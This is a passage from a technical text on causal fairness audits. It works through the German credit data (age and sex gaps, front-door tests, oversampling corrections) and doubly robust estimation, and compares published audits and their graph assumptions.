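Le Quy and colleagues counted 190 borrowers aged 25 or under in the German credit data and 810 older ones. Of the younger borrowers, 42.1% had bad loans, compared with 27.2% of the older ones. With A=1 for people over 25 and Y=1 for a good loan, the observed gap in good-loan rates is 72.8 − 57.9 = +14.9 points. Because the younger group has only 190 people, the 95% interval is wide, from about 7 to 23 points.

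The data oversample bad loans, so the gap across all the bank's loans was smaller than the gap in the data. The odds of a bad loan are about 1.95 times as high for the younger group as for the older group, and oversampling does not affect this ratio. If 5% of all the bank's loans had gone bad, the same ratio would mean that about 8.2% of younger borrowers and 4.4% of older ones had bad loans, a gap of 3.8 percentage points.

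The cutoff at 25 probably makes the gap look larger than a neutral choice would. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) traces the cutoff to a 2009 paper by Kamiran and Calders, who searched a credit dataset for the age at which the two groups differ most and found 25. They probably used the German data, in which case 14.9 points is close to the largest gap any single cutoff could give.

Hardly anything influences a person's age, so the total effect of age would equal the observed gap if the file were a fair sample of applicants. That is doubtful, because clerks chose the borrowers in it.

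### Tests in place of a causal graph

Checking the front-door criterion normally takes a causal graph. Shah and colleagues replace most of the graph with tests on the data. For the effect of age on repayment, they assume that

1. age influences repayment, directly or through other variables;
2. a hidden common cause links age and repayment;
3. the file records every variable that age directly influences, and the auditor knows which ones they are.

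Call the variables in assumption 3 B. Unless age influences repayment directly, every directed path from age to repayment passes through B. But B may still fail the front-door criterion, because another variable could influence both B and repayment. For example, someone saving for a house may have more savings and also be more careful about repaying. The method therefore looks for a set Z among the remaining columns that passes three tests:

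- B is independent of repayment among people with the same age group and the same Z.
- One part of Z, here called Z₁, is independent of age.
- The rest of Z, here called Z₂, is independent of age among people with the same B and the same Z₁.

In the simplest graph that passes, age influences B, B influences Z₂, and Z₂ influences repayment. Z₁ contains background variables that influence both B and repayment.

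age → B → Z₂ → repayment

The test of B against repayment is enough to show that the data identify the total effect, but the right formula still depends on the graph. Shah and colleagues simulated a graph that passes this test but needs a different formula. On that graph, the front-door formula missed the true effect by 0.38 on average, even with 50,000 records. They prove that the front-door formula is correct if Z passes all three tests. An auditor can use either Z, or B and Z₁ together, as the mediators, and both choices give the same answer with unlimited data.

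The tests depend on assumption 2. Suppose a recorded variable, such as region, influences both the attribute and B. The association between the attribute and B is then partly spurious, but the front-door formula would count all of it as an effect. If a hidden cause influences both the attribute and the outcome, the attribute is a collider between region and that hidden cause. Holding the attribute constant then creates an association between B and the outcome, and the test correctly fails. Without a hidden cause, the test passes even though the formula gives a wrong answer. The appendix to the preprint by Shah and colleagues includes a worked example of this kind.

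Their simulations suggest that suitable sets are uncommon. They generated random graphs of ten variables in which the attribute influenced the outcome only through chains of at least two other variables. In the sparsest graphs, a suitable Z existed in 43 cases out of 100, and in 6 when they added several more hidden causes. In graphs where the attribute could also act through a single intermediate variable, the figures were 6 and 1.

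### The German credit estimates

For the German data, Shah and colleagues split age at 25 and tried two versions of B. They searched all sets Z of up to three variables and counted a test as passed if its p-value was above 0.1. The *p-value* is the chance of seeing an association at least as strong as the one in the data if the variables were independent, so a high value means the data show little sign of an association.

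They repeated the search on 100 random splits of the file into training and test loans. To guard against independence found by chance, they drew 100 random samples of half the training data and chose the set Z with the highest median p-value. They then calculated the effect using the test loans. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| B, the variables that age directly influences | Z₁ | Z₂ | Estimate using Z | Estimate using B and Z₁ |
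|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependants, savings, job | Loan purpose, foreign-worker status | Instalment plans with other lenders | 1.25 ± 0.11 | 1.05 ± 0.18 |
| Dependants, savings | Loan purpose, checking account | Instalment plans with other lenders | 0.84 ± 0.08 | −0.46 ± 0.21 |

As proportions, the two formulas' estimates are similar with job in B (0.0125 and 0.0105) but have opposite signs without it (0.0084 and −0.0046). Shah and colleagues infer that leaving out job was a mistake and that age probably influences a person's job directly, which they find intuitive.

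They do not state which age group or which outcome they coded as 1, so a reader cannot tell whether +1.25 points means an effect in the same direction as the raw data, where older borrowers repay more often, or in the opposite direction. The effect is about a twelfth the size of the observed gap.

### What the change of sign shows

The two formulas must agree if every assumption holds, every test result is correct and the data are unlimited. A disagreement therefore means that at least one of these conditions fails, but it doesn't identify which. The two runs also differ in more than how they handle job, since the search replaced foreign-worker status with the checking account in Z₁. The formulas could also disagree because savings directly affect repayment or because a test was passed by mistake.

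Agreement between the two formulas is also weak evidence. If the mediators barely differ between the age groups, both formulas give results near zero, even if age strongly affects repayment through another path.

Chance could also produce a disagreement of this size. The published margins probably describe variation across the 100 splits, although Shah and colleagues do not define them. All the splits use the same 1,000 loans, so the margins do not show how much the estimate would change with a different sample of borrowers.

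A simplified calculation gives an idea of that variation. Suppose the whole effect runs through instalment plans with other lenders. A fifth of borrowers have one, older borrowers are 10 points less likely to have one, and having one lowers the repayment rate by 12.5 points. The front-door estimate is then 10% × 12.5 = 1.25 points, like the first figure in the table. With 190 younger and 810 older borrowers, its 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 2.3 points. That margin of 1.1 points is ten times the published 0.11, and it leaves out the uncertainty from searching for Z. A difference of 1.3 points between the two formulas is therefore poor evidence about the causes of anyone's job.

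Job probably belongs in B, because skilled work takes years of training. But the same reasoning applies to other variables. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the file also records how long borrowers have been with their current employer, how long they have lived at their present address, and their most valuable property. A 22-year-old cannot have worked ten years for the same firm, whatever their job or savings. If length of employment affects repayment, assumption 3 fails in both runs.

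### A hidden cause of age

If the estimate of 1.25 points is right and has the same sign as the gap, the remaining 13.7 points of the observed gap are spurious. By the bias formula in the previous section, a hidden factor that raises repayment by 30 points would have to be 46 points more common among older borrowers to account for those 13.7 points. It would also have to influence age or share a cause with it.

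There is no obvious candidate. Migration and early deaths among the poor can link age to other variables, but the data include few foreign workers and few elderly borrowers. Clerks who treated young applicants more strictly would have shrunk the gap, and oversampling cannot create one.

Shah and colleagues write that unobserved variables often confound the attribute and the outcome in fairness problems, and they expect assumption 2 to hold in many real settings. This is reasonable for race but much less so for age.

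Suppose instead that nothing influences age. If Z really passes the three tests, age can affect repayment only through Z, so younger and older people with the same Z repay equally often. Q(w) is then the repayment rate among people with Z = w, and the front-door formula gives back the observed gap. In a large enough sample, the estimate should have been close to 14.9 points. Since the published estimates are nowhere near that, either age has a powerful hidden cause or, far more plausibly, it affects repayment by routes other than Z.

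### The routes that the method rules out

If there were a direct arrow from age to repayment, repayment would be one of the variables in B, and the test of B against repayment could not pass. Shah and colleagues point out that no method could then identify the effect, because a direct arrow and a hidden common cause between the same two variables cannot be distinguished from the records alone. The 5-point difference within each district of the lender's table raised the same problem.

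This is a serious restriction for an audit. If the outcome were a loan decision and the lender used age as an input, a regulator would want to know about the direct arrow first. In the German data, the arrow would represent any effect of age on repayment that does not run through dependants, savings or job, such as through experience with debt or help from parents.

The conditions can also fail if a variable in B influences the outcome directly, as Shah and colleagues note. For the first version of B, the estimate therefore requires that dependants, savings and job influence repayment only through Z. Among people of the same age group with the same loan purpose and foreign-worker status, savings would then affect repayment only by changing whether the borrower had an instalment plan with another lender. But a borrower who is out of work can also use savings to pay an instalment, and a skilled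 worker may find a new job sooner than an unskilled one.

### Why the tests passed

If savings affect repayment directly, the test of B against repayment could easily have missed the effect in a file of this size. Suppose half the borrowers have savings and repay 5 percentage points more often than the others, a difference four times as large as the published effect. In a sample of 500 loans, a test with a significance threshold of 0.1 would miss this difference about two times out of three. Half of the training data is always fewer than 500 loans, and comparing only people with the same age group and the same Z weakens the test further.

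Shah and colleagues checked the chosen sets by plotting the p-values from the 100 random samples. The values were spread out, as they expected if the variables were independent. But in the savings example the p-values would also be spread out, with only about a third of them below 0.1.

The search makes the problem worse. With 16 columns left after setting aside age and the three variables in B, there are 696 possible sets of up to three variables, and up to eight ways to divide each set into Z₁ and Z₂. Picking the set with the highest median p-value favours variables whose associations are hard to detect. For example, the analysis accepted foreign-worker status as independent of age, although West Germany had mostly recruited young adults. If 29% of foreign workers in the file were 25 or under, compared with 19% of other borrowers, a test on the whole file with 50 foreign workers would miss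 the difference nearly half the time.

The sampling also affects the tests, because loans were chosen partly by whether they had gone bad. If age and loan purpose both influence repayment, this selects on a collider, which can make the two look associated in the sample when they were independent among the bank's borrowers, or hide an association that did exist. The tests may therefore not show whether the assumptions hold for those borrowers.

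Shah and colleagues found much smaller errors than with plain front-door adjustment through B once they had 1,000 simulated records. But nearly every variable in those simulations followed its causes almost exactly, so dependence was easy to detect. Repayment is much harder to predict, so the simulations do not show that 1,000 records are enough here.

Their analysis of the Adult census data is consistent with this explanation. With sex as the attribute, they tried family relationship as the only variable in B, and then relationship and occupation together. No set Z passed the test in either case. They suggest that sex may have no influence on any recorded variable outside B. The Adult file, with tens of thousands of records, may also be large enough for the tests to detect dependence that the same tests would miss in the German file.

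### Later work on the assumptions

Several later papers relax parts of the front-door criterion. Wu and Robeva keep condition 2 and replace the other two with a single weaker condition that some graphs satisfy even though they break condition 3. They also show that the formula can hold in graphs that break condition 2, but their theorem does not cover those graphs. In a simple chain from attribute to mediator to outcome, the weaker condition still fails if a hidden cause influences both the mediator and the outcome, because holding the mediator constant opens a path between the attribute and that cause. *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder* (2023) requires the criterion to hold only among people with the same values of other variables, which would allow for a recorded confounder of age and savings. *Front-door Reducibility* (2025)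 gives a rule for when an auditor can group the variables of a more complicated graph into the front-door form.

Two other works make front-door adjustment easier to use, but both require a causal graph whose arrows have already been justified. *Finding Front-Door Adjustment Sets in Linear Time* (2022) presents a fast way to find suitable mediators in the graph. R-universe's *Causal Effect Estimation via Doubly Robust One-Step Estimators and TMLE* (2026) describes an R package that determines whether back-door adjustment or an extended front-door formula identifies the effect, and then estimates it.

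An auditor without an agreed graph may get more help from *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification beyond Markov Equivalence*, where Teh, Sadeghi and Soo give a condition for identifying an effect from several candidate classes of equivalent graphs together with background knowledge. The condition is meant for cases where the assumptions behind causal discovery, such as faithfulness, may fail. Shah and colleagues also assume faithfulness, so their tests could give wrong results when effects cancel out.

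None of these methods can identify the total effect when the attribute has a direct arrow to the outcome and also shares a hidden common cause with it, so an auditor can then only report bounds. For age in the German data, the more urgent problem is the clerks' choice of borrowers, which the front-door formula does not correct. An auditor would learn more from the bank's 1970s lending rules, if they survive, than from another search for mediators.

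## Estimating the effect and stating its uncertainty

After settling on a graph under which the data identify the total effect, an auditor has to estimate the effect from a limited number of records and state how far the estimate could be off by chance. The lender's table of 1,000 applications is small enough to do the calculations by hand. In this section, the district is a confounder.

### Three ways to compute the same effect

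*Standardisation* is another name for the back-door adjustment used earlier, which averages each group's approval rates over the districts. It gave an approval rate of 72.5% with everyone in group 1 and 77.5% with everyone in group 0, a total effect of −5.0 percentage points.

*Inverse probability weighting* models group membership instead of approval rates. Group 1 makes up 80% of applicants in the prosperous district and 40% elsewhere. Each applicant gets a weight of 1 divided by the chance that someone from their district belongs to their group, so applicants whose group is less common in their district count more.

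| Group | District | Applicants | Weight | Weighted applicants | Weighted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Prosperous | 400 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 425 |
| Group 1 | Elsewhere | 200 | 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 | 500 | 300 |
| Group 0 | Prosperous | 100 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 500 | 450 |
| Group 0 | Elsewhere | 300 | 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 | 500 | 325 |

After weighting, each group has 500 people in each district, which matches the district mix of all applicants. The weighted approval rates are 725 and 775 per 1,000, the same as before.

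The two methods agree exactly here because the auditor can count every combination of group and district. With a dozen confounders, most combinations would be empty, and the auditor would need a regression or a machine-learning model to fill them in. Standardisation would then depend on a model of the outcome, and weighting would depend on a model of group membership, and either model can be wrong.

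The *doubly robust* estimator uses both models. Let m(z) be the modelled approval rate of group 1 at confounder value z, and e(z) the modelled chance of belonging to group 1. The estimate of P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) is the average, over all applicants, of

m(z) + (A / e(z)) × (Y − m(z))

The first term is the outcome model's prediction. The second corrects it using the model's errors on actual members of group 1, weighted as in the table. For group 0, the auditor uses that group's approval model and replaces A with 1 − A and e(z) with 1 − e(z).

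This method still works if one of the two models is wrong. Suppose the outcome model leaves out the district and predicts 76.7% for everyone in group 1. That implies 767 approvals per 1,000, but the weighted records contain only 725, so the correction subtracts 4.2 points and restores 72.5%. Now suppose the outcome model is right but the membership model leaves out the district. The outcome model's errors average zero within each district, so the correction still averages zero with the wrong weights.

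| Outcome model | Membership model | Everyone in group 1 | Everyone in group 0 | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses district | Uses district | 72.5% | 77.5% | −5.0 |
| Ignores district | Uses district | 72.5% | 77.5% | −5.0 |
| Uses district | Ignores district | 72.5% | 77.5% | −5.0 |
| Ignores district | Ignores district | 76.7% | 71.3% | +5.4 |

In a large sample, the error for group 1 is

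Σ P(z) × (true m(z) − modelled m(z)) × (true e(z) / modelled e(z) − 1)

Each term multiplies the error of one model by the error of the other, so when both models are slightly wrong, the error in the estimated effect is much smaller than either model's error.

This protection does not cover errors in the graph, because the graph determines which variables both models should use. If group membership influences the district, the correct answer is +5.4, which appears only in the last row of the table.

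Rajamanickam derives a doubly robust estimator for the direct effect of race in the study of 89,465 New York mortgage applications. It needs either a correct outcome model or correct models of both group membership and the mediators. The two correction terms have the wrong signs in the printed formula. With no mediators, the formula should reduce to the estimator above, but for the outcome model that ignores the district, it would instead give the lender an effect of +15.8 points. The accompanying software, CausalFair, may not contain the same mistake, but a user should test it on a case with a known answer before using it.

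### When a district holds almost nobody from one group

Poor overlap makes the estimate imprecise even when no cell is empty. Suppose only 4 of the 500 applicants in the prosperous district belonged to group 0. Each would have a weight of 125, so changing the decision on one of them would move the estimate for group 0 by 12.5 percentage points. If the lender's true approval rate for such people were 90%, this cell alone would contribute a 95% margin of error of roughly 15 points, compared with 3 points for the 100 people in the original table.

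The *effective sample size* estimates how many equally weighted people would provide as much information as the weighted sample. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the original table, the 400 members of group 0 have an effective sample size of 300. If only 4 of them are in the prosperous district, the group shrinks to 304 people and its effective sample size falls to about 16.

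Standardisation is just as fragile in this situation, but it produces no large weights to alert the auditor. A regression may even give a narrow margin of error, because it assumes that the gap between the groups is the same in both districts and so uses data from one district to fill in what is missing in the other.

The auditor has several ways out, each with a price:

- Leaving out the prosperous district gives a reliable estimate, but only for applicants who live elsewhere.
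- Merging districts fills the cells, but brings back the confounding within the merged area.
- Reporting bounds for the thin cell is safe, but the bounds may be wide.

Software may make the choice without notifying the user. FairMind, Berarducci and colleagues' program for automating the standard fairness model, adds one imaginary record for every possible value of each variable. A cell with four approvals out of four then has an approval rate of 5/6, or 83%, and an empty cell has a rate of 50%. In the earlier example of a lender with no group 0 applicants in the prosperous district, the total effect was somewhere between −9 and +31 points. This rule would give about +11, the middle of that range, although the records contain no information about the empty cell.

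Cells with few people are a particular problem when estimating direct effects, which requires comparing people with the same mediator values. In the German credit file, the codes for checking account, savings, length of employment and housing form 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 combinations. Splitting these by two groups gives 600 cells for 1,000 borrowers.

### Margins of error

The doubly robust formula also gives a margin of error. Each applicant contributes one number, the value of the formula for group 1 minus its value for group 0, and the estimate is the average of these numbers. In the lender's data, the numbers have a standard deviation of 0.89. Dividing this by the square root of the number of applications, 1,000, gives a standard error of 2.8 points, so the 95% interval for the total effect of −5.0 runs from −10.5 to +0.5. The interval includes zero, so 1,000 applications are too few to rule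 out an effect of zero.

Flexible models can make this margin too small, because a model predicts the outcomes it was fitted to better than it predicts new ones. *Cross-fitting* avoids this. Rajamanickam splits the records into five parts, fits the models on four and applies them to the fifth, and repeats this until the models have been applied to every part. Another option is the *bootstrap*, in which the auditor draws 1,000 applicants at random from the file, allowing repeats, and reruns the whole analysis, including the model fitting. The auditor repeats both steps several hundred times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

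### The sex gap in the German credit file

The usual coding of the German file classes 310 borrowers as women and 690 as men, although the 310 include single men and the 690 include all the single women. In Penn State's *Analysis of German Credit Data*, teaching material for a statistics course, the 310 account for 36.33% of the 300 bad loans and 28.72% of the 700 good ones, or 109 and 201 loans. Hurlin and colleagues also report 109 bad loans among the women, and 191 among the men.

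| Usual label | Borrowers | Bad loans | Share bad | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 310 | 109 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| Men | 690 | 191 | 27.7% | 72.3% |

With A=1 for men and Y=1 for a good loan, the observed gap is +7.5 points. Its standard error is

√(0.352 × 0.648 / 310 + 0.277 × 0.723 / 690) = 0.032

and 1.96 times this gives a 95% margin of 6.3 points, so the interval runs from 1.2 to 13.8. If both groups had repaid equally well, we would expect 93 bad loans among the 310, so the gap rests on 16 extra ones. Had the 310 accounted for 106 of the 300 bad loans instead of 109, the interval would have included zero.

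Hurlin and colleagues argue that statistical tests should replace rules of thumb that ignore sample size. The best-known is the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US employment guidelines, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a lender approves 70% of each of two groups, and an auditor looks at 20 applicants from each. By chance alone, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's in about 26% of such samples. Statistical tests can also wrongly indicate unfairness, especially when there are many of them. Hurlin and colleagues run 36 tests, applying six definitions of fairness to six scoring models. Even if every model were fair, we would expect one or two rejections at the 5% level.

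The margin of 6.3 points covers only the chance variation in who is in the file, not the coding error, which could be far larger. Of the 92 borrowers who are certainly women, 25 had bad loans, or 27%, which is below the file's average. If the women among the other 310 were exactly the 109 with bad loans, 134 of 201 women and 166 of 799 men would have had bad loans, a gap of +46 points. If they were exactly the 201 with good loans, 25 of 293 women and 275 of 707 men would have had bad loans, a gap of −30 points. Both extremes are implausible, but neither can be ruled out from the file, and neither can a gap of either sign.

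### Correcting for the oversampled bad loans

The 7.5-point gap also comes from a dataset in which 30% of loans are bad. The UCI Machine Learning Repository does not give the bank's overall share of bad loans, so correcting the gap requires assuming one, such as 5%.

1. Calculate the odds of a bad loan in each group: 109/201 = 0.542 for women and 191/499 = 0.383 for men.
2. Divide the bank's overall odds by the odds in the file: (5/95) / (300/700) = 0.123.
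3. Multiply each group's odds by this factor, which gives 0.0666 and 0.0470.
4. Turn the odds back into shares by dividing each by 1 plus itself. The result is 6.24% for women and 4.49% for men.

The gap shrinks to 1.75 points, with an interval of about 0.2 to 3.3. Different assumptions about the bank change the gap but not the odds ratio.

| Assumed share of bad loans at the bank | Women (usual coding) | Men (usual coding) | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
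|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.52% | 1.79% | 0.73 | 1.42 |
| 5% | 6.24% | 4.49% | 1.75 | 1.42 |
| 10% | 12.33% | 9.03% | 3.30 | 1.42 |
| 30%, as in the file | 35.16% | 27.68% | 7.48 | 1.42 |

Sampling bad and good loans at different rates does not change the odds ratio. Suppose the bank made B bad and G good loans to a group, and the researcher drew a fraction s of all bad loans and a fraction t of all good ones. The group's odds in the file are then sB / tG, which is the true odds B/G multiplied by s/t. This factor is the same for both groups, so it cancels when the auditor divides one group's odds by the other's. The odds ratio is 1.42, with a 95% interval of 1.06 to 1.89.

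The cancellation fails if the draw depended on sex. Fabris and colleagues note that someone discarded some records before the file became public, and nobody has published the reasons. If a fifth of the women's good loans and none of the men's had been discarded, the true odds ratio would be 1.13.

An odds ratio is also an awkward measure of a total effect. Adjusted and unadjusted odds ratios can differ even without confounding. In a hypothetical case with two equally large districts and no confounding, 80% of group 1 and 50% of group 0 repay in one district, and 50% and 20% repay in the other. The odds ratio is 4 in each district, but the overall repayment rates of 65% and 35% give an odds ratio of 3.4. A regulator also can't tell from an odds ratio how many people the effect touches.

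When there are confounders to adjust for, it is better to reweight the records than to correct the final gap, because otherwise the shares P(z) in the back-door formula describe the sample instead of the bank's borrowers. If 5% of the bank's loans are assumed to be bad, compared with 30% of the sample, each bad loan gets a weight of 0.05/0.30 = 0.17 and each good loan gets 0.95/0.70 = 1.36. The auditor uses these weights in every later step.

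Penn State's example shows what happens without a correction. It assumes that a good loan earns 35% over five years and a bad loan loses everything. Lending to everyone would then lose 5.5% of the money, since 0.7 × 0.35 − 0.3 = −0.055. With 5% bad loans instead of 30%, the same calculation gives a profit of 28%.

### Software

faircause, a package for the statistical language R by Drago Plečko, estimates the total, direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap under the standard fairness model. DoWhy, a Python library that began at Microsoft, accepts any causal graph, works out whether the data identify the effect and then estimates it. It also runs checks, such as replacing the attribute with random values, which should bring the estimate close to zero. A check of this kind can expose a faulty estimator, but it cannot show that an arrow points the wrong way.

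After computing the effects, FairMind also has a language model (GPT-5 mini) write the report from the numbers. Berarducci and colleagues tried it on the Adult census data and on the school records of 395 mathematics pupils, but not on the German credit data. On the school records, they compared its report with one that a language model wrote from the raw data. The raw-data report gave the wrong total effect, made a false statement about the mediator, and took nearly three times as much text processing to produce. This is only one comparison, and newer models would probably calculate better. Another advantage of FairMind's approach is that the language model never needs to see anyone's personal records.

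The examples in their paper have no margins of error, which matters with data on only 395 pupils. One reported effect of gender is a difference of 3.8 percentage points in the share of pupils with no failed classes. If about half the pupils are girls and four in five pupils have failed no classes, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so a fluent report can make the effect look more certain than it is.

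Merging groups can also hide effects. The program computed the total effect of race on income for six pairs of racial groups. The effects ranged from −12.6 to +9.5 points, but their average was under 1 point, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that race hardly matters.

### What an audit report must state

- The sensitive attribute, whose perception of it counts (if anyone's), and how the auditor formed the groups. If the auditor merged categories, the report gives the effect for each one as well.
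- The outcome, the value that counts as favourable, and the cutoff if the outcome depends on a score.
- The people in the records, how they got there, who is missing, and the years covered.
- Any oversampling, the true rate that the auditor used to correct it, and the source of that rate. If the rate is an assumption, the report shows the result for several values.
- The causal graph, with a reason for each disputed arrow, and the effect under every graph that remains plausible.
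- The number of people from each group in the thinnest cell, the largest weight, and what the auditor did about cells with too few people.
- The estimator, the models behind it, and the software with its version number.
- The observed gap, the total effect and the spurious part in percentage points, each with a 95% interval. If the report splits the total effect, it gives the formula for the indirect effect.
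- How strong a hidden common cause would have to be to bring the effect to zero, next to the strength of a recorded confounder.
- Known errors in the data that the interval leaves out, with bounds where the auditor can calculate them.
- How many outcomes, groupings, models and tests the auditor tried, including those that showed nothing.

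## Comparing published audits of sex in the German credit data

Published audits of sex in the German credit data report only some of these items. They also all rely on the miscoded sex column, so they compare two mislabelled groups, and no method can correct this. The audits are still instructive because they reach very different figures from the same 1,000 loans. Most of the differences come from the choice of graph, outcome and measure.

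### Chiappa's graph

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, drew a graph for these data that later papers have reused, usually citing the version that Chiappa published alone in 2019. It contains sex, age, the borrower's finances (checking account, savings and housing), the loan terms (amount and duration) and the credit risk, good or bad. Sex can influence the credit risk in three ways:

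sex → finances → credit risk

sex → loan terms → credit risk

sex → credit risk

Age has the same three routes. Nothing in this graph influences sex or age, so the total effect of sex on repayment equals the observed gap of 7.5 points in favour of the supposed men, with an interval that almost reaches zero.

The graph leaves out 13 of the 20 characteristics in the file, including job, length of employment, credit history and loan purpose. If sex affects repayment through someone's job, that influence becomes part of the direct arrow, because "direct" here means only that the effect bypasses five particular columns.

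Chiappa and Gillam wanted a prediction model that ignores the unfair influences of sex and keeps the fair ones. They classed its direct influence and its influence through finances as unfair, and kept its influence through loan terms. On 300 test loans, their model was right 76% of the time whether or not they removed the unfair influences. Calling every loan good would be right about 70% of the time, so the model was only slightly more accurate than that baseline to begin with.

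Other authors acknowledge that little evidence supports such graphs. Chikahara takes a graph for these data from earlier papers because nobody knows the true one. In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023) use a smaller version with only savings and loan amount as mediators, which they say they chose for illustration.

Bothmann and colleagues try to construct the records that women would have if sex had no effect. They replace each woman's loan amount, which has some percentile among women of her age, with the amount at the same percentile among men of that age. They adjust her savings and her credit risk in the same way and train a new model on the adjusted records. Women's predicted chances of a good loan rose, with a p-value below 10⁻¹². The largest increases, 20 percentage points, were for borrowers aged 20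 and 22, whom the paper lists as the most discriminated against.

That p-value is weak evidence about sex and repayment, because the test takes as given an adjustment based on a gap between the groups that is barely distinguishable from zero. The coding error harms the list of individuals more, since a 20-year-old coded "female" may well be an unmarried man.

Bothmann and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data. When the causal graph was correct, the method reduced the difference in predicted risk between the sexes from 11.2 points to −0.2. When the ages of men and women differed but the graph, like Chiappa's, had no arrow between sex and age, a difference of 3.6 points remained.

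### Two loan officers who disagree about one arrow

*Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) simulates two loan officers who judge the same 300 borrowers. One uses Chiappa's graph, and the other uses that graph without the direct arrow from sex to credit risk. Álvarez fits both models to the other 700 loans, and each officer approves anyone whose predicted chance of a good loan is at least 70%. Álvarez subtracts the men's approval rate from the women's. The table reverses those signs, so a positive number means men do better.

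| | With the direct arrow | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (0.5 is guessing) | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| Women approved | 24.0% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| Observed gap in approvals | +59.4 points | +17.0 points |
| Effect of setting everyone's sex | +45.0 points | −9.7 points |
| Same effect, keeping individual differences | +15.0 points | −3.7 points |

The officers disagree about 65 of the 300 borrowers, or 21.7%. Both models barely beat guessing, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer either graph.

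The officers behave differently because the direct arrow has two meanings in this experiment. In the data, it means that sex influences repayment. In the officer's scoring, it means that the officer uses sex to decide, so the officer who believes that sex affects repayment directly also gives women lower scores because they are women. The +45.0 and −9.7 points are therefore effects of sex on approvals by two imaginary lenders. They do not estimate the effect of sex on the real bank's decisions, which cannot be estimated from this file because the bank approved everyone in it.

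Álvarez concludes that bias is always relative to someone's causal model, and avoids assuming a single true model for systems that involve people. This fairly describes disputes that no evidence can settle, but it fits the two officers less well, since anyone could check whether an officer uses sex by changing the sex on a form and leaving the rest as it is.

Subtracting the effect from the observed gap in the table leaves a spurious part of 14.4 points with the arrow and 26.7 without it. Under Chiappa's graph nothing causes sex, so the spurious part should be close to zero. The most likely explanation is that the people labelled as women are younger than those labelled as men, which would not be surprising because the group labelled as women contains all the single men. In that case, the method of Bothmann and colleagues would have left part of the difference in place here too.

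### How a small shift in probability becomes a large gap

Deleting the arrow changes the predicted chances only slightly, by about 5 points with everyone set to female and about 3 with everyone set to male. The effect on approvals is much larger because the cutoff lies where most of the predictions are. About 70% of the loans in the file are good, and a model that barely distinguishes between borrowers gives nearly everyone a chance close to 70%. Álvarez set the cutoff at 70% to match that share.

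Suppose a model gives men an average chance of 72% and women an average of 66%, and that the predictions in each group follow a bell curve. The gap in approvals then depends on the cutoff and on the standard deviation of the predictions, a measure of how widely they spread:

| Cutoff | Gap if the standard deviation is 5 points | Gap if it is 14 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 7 points |
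| 70% | 44 points | 17 points |
| 83% | 1 point | 10 points |

The difference in predicted chances is 6 points in every cell. The file's cost table implies the last cutoff. A 44-point gap can therefore shrink to 1 point without any change in the model.

This also explains why Álvarez gets both 45.0 and 15.0 points for the officer who uses sex. The larger figure seems to come from giving every borrower the average finances and loan terms for their sex and age, which bunches the predictions together. The smaller figure keeps each borrower's own differences from those averages. A total effect on approvals is the change in the share of the whole population that gets a loan, including people who differ from the averages, so 15.0 and −3.7 points are closer to total effects than 45.0 and −9.7.

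The statistical evidence for the arrow itself is weak. Its coefficient is 0.383 with a standard error of 0.190, barely two standard errors from zero. The odds that a man's loan is good are 1.47 times the odds for a woman with the same age, finances and loan terms, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 2.13. A different random choice of 700 loans could easily have produced an interval that includes 1.

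In another experiment, Álvarez gives the officers the same graph but different coefficients, 0.383 for one and 0.003, which is two standard errors lower, for the other. With everyone set to male, their predictions differ by about 8 points, as much as the whole direct effect. Two lenders who agreed on the graph could therefore disagree this much because of sampling error alone.

Deleting the arrow does not guarantee a smaller effect either. Álvarez repeated the comparison with gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many small decision trees. Setting everyone's sex changed the predictions by 7.7 points with the arrow and 11.1 points without it, because the model recovered some information about sex from finances and loan terms.

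### Decisions that change with sex

Kareem and Çeliktaş, in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, measure a different quantity that they call the causal harm rate, the share of people whose decision would change if their sex changed along forbidden routes only, while everything on permitted routes stayed the same. On the German data, they assume a forbidden direct arrow from sex to the decision and get a harm rate of 20.4%, while the observed gap in approvals is 8.7 points. They conclude that ordinary fairness measures understate the harm.

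The harm rate counts changes in both directions, whereas a gap subtracts one direction from the other. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, a model would approve 146 only if they were men and 58 only if they were women. The harm rate is 20.4% (204 people), but the gap is 8.8 percentage points (88 people). A model could also have a high harm rate and no gap. An auditor who wants to compare the two should report how many people gain and how many lose.

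Kareem and Çeliktaş report an interval of 18.9% to 22.1%, which is narrower than the 17.9% to 22.9% interval for a simple count of 204 people in 1,000. Their interval also does not account for uncertainty about whether the direct arrow exists or which borrowers are women.

Their synthetic data show how much the assumed causal arrow matters. They generated 10,000 applicants to match summary figures from Palestinian banking supervision. In one version, they built in discrimination against women that lowers the log odds of a favourable outcome by 0.6, which reduces its probability by at most 15 percentage points. The trained model approved 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women.

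| Graph used for the audit | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Correct graph, with the direct arrow | 43.0% |
| Direct arrow left out | 1.2% |
| Correct graph plus an arrow that does not exist | 44.5% |

When the graph omits the direct arrow, the harm rate falls to the value found in data with no built-in discrimination, even though the model and the applicants are the same in every row. An audit cannot find harm along a path that its graph leaves out, however badly the model treats women. Including an unnecessary arrow caused little error, because the data could be used to show that its influence was small.

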